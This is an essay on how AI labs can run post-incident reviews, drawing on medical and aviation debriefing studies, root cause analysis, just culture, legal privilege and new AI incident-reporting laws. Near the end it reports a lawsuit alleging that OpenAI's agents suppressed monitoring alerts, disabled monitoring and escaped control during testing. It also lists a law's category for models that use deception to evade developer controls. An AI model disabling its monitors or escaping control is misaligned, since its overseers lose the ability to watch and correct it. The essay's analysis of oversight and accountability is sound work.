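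Facilitated debriefs look three times as effective as the others, but only two samples lacked a facilitator, and all three of the extreme samples had one. The figure for unstructured debriefs comes from a single sample. The largest gap, between 1.20 and 0.41, mostly disappears without the extreme samples. The rest may partly reflect how researchers measured the results, since discussing teamwork could help teams equally in both groups of studies but the benefit could appear smaller when researchers score each member separately.

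In a later, larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews work better when they match their target, whether a team or an individual, but their results on facilitators differ from the 2013 paper's. Teams did best when they led their own reviews, and self-led reviews also did well when combined with objective recordings of the event. According to QIC-WD's summary, individuals working on their own performance did better with an expert leading, and recordings then mattered less.

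The two analyses also differ on recordings, which made almost no difference in the 2013 analysis but consistently helped in Keiser and Arthur's. Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews were more effective in the military, but that the degree of structure made little difference in healthcare. QIC-WD says that structure doesn't matter, which leaves out the military result.

Keiser and Arthur's conclusion about facilitators is probably better supported, because the 2013 paper had few unfacilitated samples. But these comparisons are across studies, and the groups may differ in other ways. Teams that led their own reviews may have been more experienced or had easier tasks, and soldiers and nurses differ in many ways besides how they hold debriefs.

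A comparison within one study avoids this problem. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* describes a randomised pilot in which a facilitator led some teams' debriefs and other teams led their own. The facilitated teams improved by 1.2 points on a ten-point teamwork scale, and the self-guided teams by 1.4. The difference was not statistically significant, and its plausible range ran from 1.1 points in favour of self-guidance to 0.7 in favour of a facilitator. Teams' starting scores had a standard deviation of about one point, so the pilot could have missed an effect as large as the average benefit of holding a debrief at all.

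*Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* reports another experiment, in which groups that debriefed with a written guide to teamwork topics repeated themselves less and covered more of the relevant topics than groups without one. Their teamwork in the last simulated emergency was not significantly better, but the test had very little statistical power. The unguided groups may have repeated a topic because they needed to discuss it further or because they had run out of ideas.

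Self-led debriefs attract interest partly because they cost less, as *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* notes. Kumar and Somerville (2024) write in *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* that how and why such debriefs affect results is still undetermined.

A lab's on-call engineers resemble the teams in these studies, so they could reasonably review their own response to an incident using the logs. A failed release involves several departments, and each may prefer an explanation that blames another. A facilitator with no stake in the answer is more useful there, though this is an inference that neither meta-analysis tested.

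### Moderators and presentations in hospitals

Hospital reviewers give similar advice, based on weaker evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend an independent moderator, a fixed number of cases and an audience from several professions. Steel and colleagues repeat these recommendations. They also describe a study by Endicott's team in which a defined structure for presentations helped people in a surgical department identify adverse events and made the conference more educational.

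In the French conferences that François and colleagues scored for their improvement work, presenters used a standard format with slides or other visual aids in 25 of the 31 higher-scoring conferences, compared with eight of the other 28. Unlike the result for themed meetings, this difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The higher-scoring conferences also ran longer, with a median of 118 minutes against 80, and their organizers more often sent out an agenda beforehand. Few nurses attended in either group (a median of 9% against 2%).

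A standard presentation format may help because it prompts presenters to include facts they would otherwise skip, or it may only be a sign of a well-organised department. Twelve of the higher-scoring conferences were in anaesthesia and intensive care, compared with two of the others, so specialty could explain part of the gap in scores.

Experts disagree about what a case shows, which is one reason to have many people in the room. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees judged each of 22 cases anonymously. On average, half of them saw a problem with the quality of care and half saw none. They identified a problem with a doctor (37%) more often than a problem with the system (27%). If the most senior person gives an opinion first and the others defer to it, the group may record as its finding a view that only half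 its members held.

### Root cause analysis and its critics

Many hospitals use root cause analysis to structure their explanation of what happened. Reviewers read the documents, interview the people involved and diagram the sequence of events and its possible causes. They then choose actions and plan how to measure the results, according to *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention*. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* recommends first marking the points where events could have gone differently and substantially changed the outcome.

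A popular shortcut is to ask "why" up to five times. For the discharge letter with the missing blood thinner, the chain might run like this:

1. Why did the letter omit the drug? The model treated "on hold" as "stopped".
2. Why? The system prompt asked for "current medicines".
3. Why? Someone had copied the prompt from another clinic, where doctors rarely pause drugs.
4. Why did nobody check it? No one was responsible for the hospital's prompts.
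5. Why? Managers had bought the system as office software.

This account is plausible and leads to a sensible action, putting someone in charge of prompts. But a second team could start with the doctor who signed the letter and arrive at staffing levels, and a third could ask why the lab's tests contained no paused drugs. Each chain leaves out the other two. The last "why" may also not be the best place to act. A program that compares every letter with the patient's list of medicines would catch the omission whoever was responsible for the prompt.

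Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, argue that the method's name encourages people to look for one cause. Their main example is a routine cataract operation in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The investigators found that two lenses were in the operating room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, arranged training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

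The hospital had fixed the particular way the first error happened but had not made it much harder to implant a wrong lens.

Peerally and colleagues' other criticisms concern the people who do the analysis. They are usually local staff with little training in investigation, working to a deadline of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. Because they have to go on working with the colleagues they interview, they may stop at a cause that everyone finds convenient and leave out any that their organisation seems unable to change. The analysis also faces the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome but nobody is responsible for it or for putting it right. Some of these people, such as equipment suppliers, are outside the hospital's control.

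These arguments rest on examples and earlier research, and they don't show that another method would do better. Peerally and colleagues still consider root cause analysis promising, but want trained investigators to do it and hospitals to analyse similar incidents together. The case against it is stronger for rare and complicated events. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, reports that root cause analysis dominates the literature even though investigators of suicides rarely find a root cause.

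Hospital investigators usually have to argue about which cause mattered most. Replaying an AI failure removes some of that guesswork, but it can't establish why a manager approved a release, so explanations of that decision remain open to all of these criticisms.

### Judging a decision after the outcome

Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, this hindsight bias distorts investigations because knowing the outcome makes it harder to imagine alternatives, so the chain of causes that investigators find looks like the only possible one. People generally don't notice the bias in themselves, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, which recommends examining the situation as it appeared to the people involved at the time, including their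 uncertainty.

Suppose a lab tested a new version of its model before release and found that it dropped a medicine from 3 of 200 test letters. After a patient has a stroke, that result looks like a warning somebody ignored. The reviewers should find out what earlier versions scored. If nine of the previous ten had each dropped a medicine from two to five letters, and nobody had reported any harm, the result would have looked ordinary, and the lab's mistake was accepting that error rate for years. If the earlier versions had dropped none in 2,000 letters, the new version was clearly worse, and the reviewers should ask who saw the result and how they interpreted it.

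The reviewers could also show the release file to colleagues who don't know what happened and ask whether they would have approved it. Mixing in a couple of files from releases that went well would help keep the request from revealing that this one went badly. They should ask several people, since the surgeons in the 22 cases disagreed so much. If staff in general were evenly split, five of them would all give the same answer only about 6% of the time, so a unanimous panel is evidence that staff lean that way. A three-to-two split suggests that the decision was a close call, and that the lab needs a clearer rule more than a different manager.

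### Blameless reviews and just culture

In blameless postmortems such as Google's, the writers start by assuming good faith and look for why people had wrong or incomplete information. This works well for most outages, but the method isn't designed to discover bad faith.

Just culture, which many hospitals have adopted, allows for that possibility. Its usual form distinguishes three kinds of conduct and treats each differently. The examples here are invented.

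| Conduct | Usual response | Example in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error:** a slip or misjudgment | Support the person and change the conditions that made the error easy | An engineer loads an old system prompt because two files have almost the same name |
| **Risky conduct:** a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or believes is justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | A team skips a nine-hour test before small updates because it has never found anything |
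| **Recklessness:** consciously taking a serious risk without good reason | Disciplinary action | A manager knows that a model reveals patients' records and releases it without telling anyone |

The classification should depend on what people did and knew, not on how much harm resulted. The team that skips the test has behaved the same way whether or not the update turns out to be faulty.

BWH Bulletin's *Quality Rounds* (2017) describes an adverse event at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, after which the radiology department's first instinct was to dismiss an employee. One of the speakers summed up the difficulty: "Was this person the risk, or was this system the risk?" After discussing the case under just culture principles, everyone agreed that punishing one person would not prevent a recurrence. The account comes from the hospital's own newsletter, but it is a useful example of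 people abandoning their first reaction after a structured discussion.

The boundaries between the categories are less clear than they look in the table. Some hospitals use flow charts to decide who is culpable, but Peerally and colleagues object that these charts imply conduct is either acceptable or unacceptable and take too little account of the disorder in which people work. For example, a manager who releases a model with one test unfinished may be taking a shortcut that the whole company takes every month. It would be unfair to call that reckless only because a patient was harmed this time, but it wasn't an honest error either, because the manager knew the test was unfinished.

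### Whether anonymity helps

Some hospitals try to reduce blame by leaving out names. In their 2015 survey of American emergency medicine programmes, Aaronson and colleagues defined a conference as fully anonymous if the presenter named none of the doctors involved and those doctors neither presented the case nor answered questions about it. In a partly anonymous conference, those doctors might have to comment. Ten percent of programmes had full anonymity, 21% had partial anonymity and 69% had neither.

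*Anonymity Decreases the Punitive Nature of a Departmental Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (Jansson, Schuur and colleagues, 2019) examined anonymity in a single department. Steel and colleagues report that it had no effect on how educational people found the conference or on whether the discussion focused on systems or individuals. Participants still supported it as a way to achieve a just culture. The benefit named in the paper's title is that the conference became less punitive.

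A larger survey of 1,002 residents in 33 programmes, *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. Of the residents whose conferences were anonymous, 3.9% said the meeting felt punitive, compared with 12.2% of the others. Residents with anonymous conferences were also somewhat more likely to say that discussions focused on system errors (82% against 75%). The groups hardly differed on whether the conference was educational, whether mistakes led to improvements, or whether they felt comfortable submitting their own cases (69% in both).

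The analysis treated the residents as independent, although about 30 came from each programme and attended the same meetings. If answers within a programme were even slightly correlated (a ρ of 0.05 in the earlier formula), the difference on system errors would no longer be significant, though the difference in punitiveness would remain so. The difference in punitiveness may still not be due to anonymity, since departments that choose to leave out names may treat people more gently in other ways.

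Residents described drawbacks of anonymity. One disliked that the doctor in the case could not stand up and explain the decision. Another noted that the senior doctor who had made most of the decisions was absent. Some conferences let people identify themselves. This gave one resident a sense of closure, but another said colleagues then found it hard to comment honestly. At a conference that used names, one resident found it helpful to watch more experienced doctors accept responsibility.

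People also don't seem to need anonymity to come forward. *Improved incident reporting* (2014) describes a large emergency department where staff reported more incidents after it introduced a non-punitive review process that used names.

In a lab, full anonymity would rarely work. Software records who changed what, and everyone on a small team knows who trained the model. Anonymity would also exclude the people who can explain their reasoning, which no transcript contains. Leaving names out of the written report is easier and still avoids telling thousands of colleagues who made the mistakes.

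### Whether blamelessness protects managers

A blameless review may protect the wrong people. An engineer who types a faulty command leaves a record of it and has good reason to fear punishment. A manager who cuts testing from two weeks to three days may leave no record, and already has more power over what the review says. If both get the same protection, the engineer's mistake still appears in the timeline, while the manager's decision may appear only as "time pressure", as if nobody had caused it.

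Defenders of blamelessness can reply that accountability belongs in a separate process, a view Peerally and colleagues share. They accept that investigators in other dangerous industries don't set out to assign blame, but think it clearly wrong to ignore neglect or unacceptable behaviour. They want investigators to concentrate on learning, with clear rules for when to refer a case to a regulator or a court. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on investigators being willing to refer their own superiors.

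Another reply is that people can be accountable without being punished, by explaining what they did and helping to put it right. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release of his that had taken down a critical service. He had reversed it within four minutes. The audience, which included the founders, applauded, and colleagues awarded him two small bonuses. Everyone knew who was responsible, and he gave a full account. But this was an easy case, since he had tested the release thoroughly and limited the damage by reacting quickly. A manager who had overruled a failed test would be less likely to get applause.

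Dismissing a manager also leaves the deadline in place for the next manager. That is a good reason to examine who set the deadline and why, so this point supports the objection as much as it answers it.

The objection is therefore right about many reviews in practice. Aaronson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that hospitals could start by giving residents anonymity while senior doctors remain publicly accountable for their cases. They also proposed talking privately with each resident afterwards, so that anonymity didn't remove personal responsibility. One of the four researchers partly disagreed, and thought that naming people in a supportive meeting could help them develop professionally. Still, protecting junior staff more than senior staff fits the difference in power, and a lab could adopt the same rule.

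### An agenda for an AI review

No study has tested an agenda for AI case reviews, so what follows is an inference from the evidence above. For a serious failure after a release, the lab needs people from five areas, because each holds facts that the others lack:

- Training staff know what changed in the model's data and rewards.
- Evaluation staff know which situations the tests covered and how the results compared with earlier versions.
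- Product staff know what customers had asked for and where the release date came from.
- Security staff know who could reach the system and whether misuse could explain the event.
- Operations staff know what the monitors showed and how long it took to withdraw the model.

The person who approved the release and whoever set its date should attend too. A facilitator from another part of the company, who reports to neither of them, should lead the discussion. The facilitator needs to know enough to follow the logs but should let the participants explain what happened. *Enhancing your practice* reports that in the US Army's after-action review, the leader likewise asks open questions and soldiers assess their own performance.

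| Minutes | Item | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | Purpose and rules | The facilitator explains who will see the notes and what would lead to a referral |
| **15** | Timeline and replay results | Participants correct the facts before anyone discusses causes |
| **20** | What each group expected and knew | Junior staff speak first, so that they don't defer to their managers |
| **20** | The release decision | The approver describes the choice as it looked at the time |
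| **15** | Causes | Everyone writes down possible causes before the discussion, including decisions about dates, staff and test limits |
| **15** | Decisions | The group chooses changes and a person responsible for each |

Each participant writes down causes separately because a group that hears one convincing explanation may stop looking for others. The facilitator can then ask which causes the team has tested by replay and which are still guesses.

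The release decision is the hardest item to discuss. "Why did you release it when the test had found errors?" already contains a verdict, and invites the approver to defend the decision. These questions ask for the same information in a way that is easier to answer honestly:

- Which results did you see, and when?
- What did you expect to happen if the errors reached customers?
- What would a two-week delay have cost, and who would have had to agree to it?
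- Which result would have made you stop the release?
- Would someone else in your job have decided differently?

The fourth question is particularly useful. If the approver cannot name a result that would have stopped the release, the test had no influence on the decision, and running more tests would not have helped. The lab should then agree on a limit before its next release. The blind panel can help with the last question, which the approver is poorly placed to answer.

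The report can criticise a decision without attacking anyone. Google gives the example of an engineer who angrily complains that an entire system needs rewriting and threatens to do it himself if it wakes him once more. The blameless version proposes the same rewrite and explains why it is needed. Similarly, a lab's report could state that "the product director set the release date before the evaluation team had estimated how long testing would take". This identifies the decision and the role of the person who made it, so the company can change how it sets dates. Writing only that "testing was rushed" would be kinder to the director, but it wouldn't show the company what to change.

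If the answers suggest that someone knowingly hid a serious danger, the facilitator should stop that part of the discussion and refer the matter to whoever handles discipline, under the rule announced at the start. If the questioning continues, the review becomes the disciplinary hearing that participants were told it would not be, and people will say less at the next review.

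## Confidentiality, legal privilege and duties to report

A facilitator can promise that a review will not become a disciplinary hearing, but cannot promise that courts and regulators will never read the notes. A report that traces a failure to the product director's choice of release date can help a lab change how it sets dates, but it would also help a lawyer suing the lab on behalf of a patient who had a stroke.

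In medicine and transport, laws protect some of what people say after a failure. No comparable law covers AI labs, so they rely on ordinary legal privilege, which stops opponents from demanding certain communications and documents or using them in court. Meanwhile, several new laws require labs to report their worst failures.

### How medicine and transport protect candour

Some protections limit who may read what a review produces. Others let anyone read it but limit what readers may do with it.

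| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **US state peer-review laws** | Records and discussions of a hospital's review committee | Medical records; most claims under federal law; details vary by state |
| **Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 (US)** | Analyses that a hospital or doctor prepares for a registered patient safety organisation | Medical records; reports that other laws require; some criminal cases |
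| **NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System** | The reporter's identity and, usually, freedom from fines and licence suspensions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| **Bar on using US transportation accident reports** | The National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, which nobody may use in a damages suit | The Board's factual reports |
| **Health Services Safety Investigations Body (England)** | Statements and other material that its investigators gather | Serious continuing dangers; cases in which the High Court orders disclosure |

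Under the 2005 Act, a patient safety organisation collects cases from many hospitals and looks for patterns. A patient who sues can't obtain the analyses the hospital prepared for that organisation, but she can obtain her medical record and have her lawyer question the staff under oath. Under federal guidance from 2016, a hospital also can't use the Act to shield a record that another law required it to make. Voters can remove state protection too, as Florida's did in 2004 when they overrode much of the state's peer-review law by giving patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

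The Act covers healthcare providers. If a hospital's AI system left out a blood thinner, the hospital could probably protect its analysis of the failure by preparing it for a patient safety organisation, but the lab that built the model could not protect its own analysis this way.

NASA's system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In 1974 an airliner hit a ridge on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing, but their company had warned only its own pilots. NASA has collected reports of such incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove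 the name, which a fully anonymous system would not allow. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

The transportation board publishes its reports, including its view of the probable cause, but the law keeps those reports out of damages suits. Lawyers may use the board's separate factual reports, and its investigators may testify about what they observed but not about their opinions. An injured passenger can therefore use the board's facts in court but has to hire an expert to argue about the cause.

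England's national investigation body, which opened in October 2023, combines both approaches. It keeps interviews confidential and publishes a final report that courts generally may not use to decide who is liable. The High Court can release protected material if the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. These rules cover only the cases the national body investigates, so a hospital's own review is not protected by them. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving the body into the regulator that inspects hospitals. The move would test whether staff still speak freely when investigators work alongside inspectors.

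### Whether protection raises reporting

Very few studies test the effects of legal protection, and none appears to show that protection alone makes patients or passengers safer. In Denmark, a law passed in 2001 made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and largely exempted the controllers who filed them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs the service, reported that it received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the company also launched and publicised a new reporting system, and some of the reports may have described events that nobody would have bothered to report before.

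*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. People are rarely blamed for these collisions, so the figure may show how complete reporting can be when people have little to fear. It may also reflect how easy the collisions are to notice.

A 2019 report by the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further events. This is the hospitals' own opinion, and those that found the service useless had probably left or never joined. Reporting rose at the emergency department with named, non-punitive reviews, which suggests that fear of punishment may matter more than secrecy.

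Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few are meant both to teach and to hold companies to account. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for what they report. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA alone runs eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Their reading of how the older industries work is sensible, but a survey of existing designs can't show that the separation made anyone safer.

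### What protects a lab's review today

In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees at every level who speak to the company's lawyers, but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer may refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer about a failed test, but she still has to say whether the test failed if asked.

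The work-product rule covers documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes obtain the factual parts by showing a substantial need, but a lawyer's opinions get stronger protection. A routine case review doesn't fit the rule well, because its purpose is to prevent the next failure.

Companies have tested these limits after data breaches. When an intruder took the data of more than 100 million Capital One customers and applicants in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and write a report. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for the same kind of work, on essentially the same terms. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if no lawsuit had been likely. The bank had also given the report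 to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

Other courts have looked for the same signs. In 2015 a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the documents produced in an investigation for its lawyers, partly because a separate team had investigated for ordinary business purposes. In 2017 another court protected a report on a breach at the credit agency Experian, whose lawyers had not given the full report to the company's own incident response team. In 2021 a court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce its report, after finding that the firm had not really run a second investigation and had used the report to deal with the breach. These trial court decisions do not bind other courts, but they give companies an incentive to keep a report from the people who could learn from it, because doing so makes the report easier to protect.

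A separate rule protects the changes a company makes afterwards. In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the company had been negligent or its product defective. If a hospital starts checking every letter against the patient's medicines, a patient generally can't use that decision to show that it should have done so earlier. Many courts don't extend the rule to the analysis that led to the change.

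Protection may be weaker still in Europe. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice does not recognise privilege for a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If the European Commission took the same view in AI cases, a lab would need outside lawyers to keep even legal advice confidential.

### When lawyers run the review

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods examined the effects of these incentives in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations. Lawyers also often restrict who inside the company may see the findings. The interviews can't show how often this causes a second breach, but the process interviewees described removes several of the steps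 by which a case leads to a change.

A lab that reviewed a faulty release this way might have a lawyer interview the training, evaluation and product staff one at a time. Each would describe their part without hearing the others, so the group would never discover that the evaluation team had sent its warning to a manager who had changed jobs. The lawyer might work this out and advise the company well on its liability, but the engineers preparing the next release would receive only a two-line instruction with no explanation, and the hospitals using the model might receive nothing. This resembles what happened before the 1974 crash, except that here the information would not even reach colleagues in the same company.

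Lawyers still have good reasons to be involved. People who fear being sued or prosecuted need advice, and a careless email can mislead a jury. It seems better for a lab to copy Target's arrangement, with a small legal investigation for legal questions and an ordinary case review for everything else. The case review would not be privileged, so participants would have to write as if an opponent might read it. Google and Etsy have long encouraged candid postmortems without a special statute protecting them, although few of their outages injure anyone.

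### What labs have to report

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues list as four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
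- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, which is the prospect of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Illinois's governor signed a similar law with reporting requirements in July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

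A missing blood thinner that caused a stroke would probably fall outside all four categories, since nobody lost control of the model and one patient is far below the threshold. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incidents" more broadly, to include any malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, but Article 73 requires reports only for high-risk systems. If the letter-writing system counted as a medical device, most of its incidents would fall under the reporting rules for devices instead.

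| | Deadline | When it applies | Secrecy of filed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 | Exempt from public-records requests |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | From 1 January 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | In practice, with the duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities must protect confidential information |
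| **EU code for general-purpose models** | As Article 73, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Now, for companies that have signed | Authorities must protect confidential information |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, an amendment postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, EU law has required companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The EU code that spells out this duty is voluntary.

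The deadlines leave little time to explain an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period can start before a company is sure an incident has occurred, as soon as it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A lab that finds such facts in its logs on Monday morning has until Thursday morning to report, whereas the UK institute's replay results took more than two months.

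The American laws don't require a company to report a cause. California's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Both states let a company amend its report later, so a lab can meet the deadline with facts and leave out its hypotheses. In Europe, under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In effect, this preserves the conditions needed to replay the failure until then.

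Keeping reports from the public only partly protects companies. California's attorney general and emergency services office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who can sue the company. Neither state's reporting section bars the use of a report in court. The transportation board, by contrast, publishes its conclusions, but they can't be used in damages suits. The public will see only anonymised totals from the state reports, in annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

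Sending a regulator the full case review would be riskier than sending a factual report. Most American courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from other opponents.

### Whether disclosure invites penalties

California opened a formal investigation in August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

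The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. It cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A lawyer at another lab could easily conclude that publishing less is safer.

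But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also says California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found. If that is right, disclosure alone can't explain the suit, because Anthropic also disclosed break-ins and is not a defendant. The scale of the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over the subpoenas are both plausible reasons for the difference.

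The claims Smalley describes are based on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. Neither claim depends on a report under SB 53. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 events once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. But a court could count violations in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it operates.

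*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. As of early December, the Commission said it had only sent questions and was assessing the replies. Whether the EU AI Act applies is disputed, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests.

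So voluntary disclosure has not kept regulators away from either company, but no regulator has yet fined a lab over these incidents. The effect on other companies will depend partly on how likely a hidden failure is to come out. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in yearly sales could face the maximum European fine, $300 million, for an incident. If it discloses, it expects a 10% chance of that fine, an average cost of $30 million. If it hides the incident and the truth emerges, assume it pays the full $300 million plus $1 million, New York's maximum penalty for a first failure to report. Hiding is then cheaper whenever:

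p × 301 < 30

Here p is the chance that the truth comes out, and its break-even value is about 10%. The penalty for failing to report barely affects that value. If regulators halved the fine for companies that reported promptly, it would fall to about 5%. Protection for employees who report problems should also help, by raising p. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that leniency towards prompt disclosure could do more than a small fine for failing to report.

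Medicine offers some evidence that being open about errors need not increase liability. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. A later Massachusetts study that used comparison hospitals found that similar programmes did not make liability worse. But those hospitals were dealing with patients they had offered to compensate, and a lab facing a state attorney general is in a quite different position.

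### What injured people and the public lose

The case for secrecy assumes that people will say more in the review, that the organisation will learn more, and that fewer people will get hurt. Some evidence suggests that protection increases reporting, but there is little evidence for the other two steps. It is much more certain that secrecy makes it harder for an injured person to find out what went wrong. A patient who has had a stroke may not know that a model wrote her discharge letter. Even if she knows, she can't tell from the letter whether the hospital's database, its instructions or the lab's model caused the omission.

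She may want an explanation, or an assurance that the hospital has fixed the problem, as well as money. England recognises this with a duty of candour, which requires hospitals to tell patients about serious safety incidents, give a truthful account of the known facts and apologise. The duty applies alongside the national body's confidential interviews, so the law there does not require patients to give up a truthful account to protect the safety of future patients.

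Secrecy can also protect decisions that deserve criticism. If a lab's managers know that nothing said in a review can be disclosed, they may raise embarrassing facts there to keep them secret. Other labs lose too, because a failure in one company's model may reveal a weakness that all of them share, and they can't learn how to avoid it from anonymised annual totals.

On balance, this favours narrow protection. People are most easily deterred from speaking frankly when they are giving opinions about colleagues, admitting doubts or guessing at causes. Injured people mainly need records, test results and dates, most of which exist whether or not anyone speaks frankly.

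### Protecting opinions but not facts

The transportation board's rules separate facts from conclusions, and the 2005 Act separates the medical record from the hospital's analysis. A law for AI case reviews could make a similar division. No country appears to have tried this, so the proposal is an inference from transportation and medicine.

| Open to injured people and regulators | Protected |
|---|---|
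| Transcripts, logs, model version and settings | What participants say in the meeting |
| Test results from before the release, and who received them when | Opinions on whether a colleague decided well |
| The set-up and results of each replay | Untested hypotheses, notes and drafts |
| The changes the company made, though not as proof of fault | Options the group considered and rejected |

Replay results are the hardest to classify. They come from the review, so a company could argue that they are part of its analysis. But an injured patient can't repeat the experiment without the same model, whereas a passenger's expert can at least examine the wreckage. If a lab could withhold the finding that changing one label prevented most of the omissions, it would control nearly all the evidence about the cause. Requiring labs to disclose these results might discourage them from running replays.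 A law could reduce that risk by requiring labs to keep the model version and inputs for several years, so that a court could order a replay even if the lab hadn't run one.

The division also needs a rule for facts that first come up in conversation. Suppose an engineer says in the meeting that a director told her to skip a test. Her words would be protected, but a lawyer could still ask her and the director under oath whether it happened. Once the lab confirms that the director gave the instruction, it should add this to the factual timeline. Otherwise, it could treat any inconvenient fact as protected opinion by never recording it outside the meeting.

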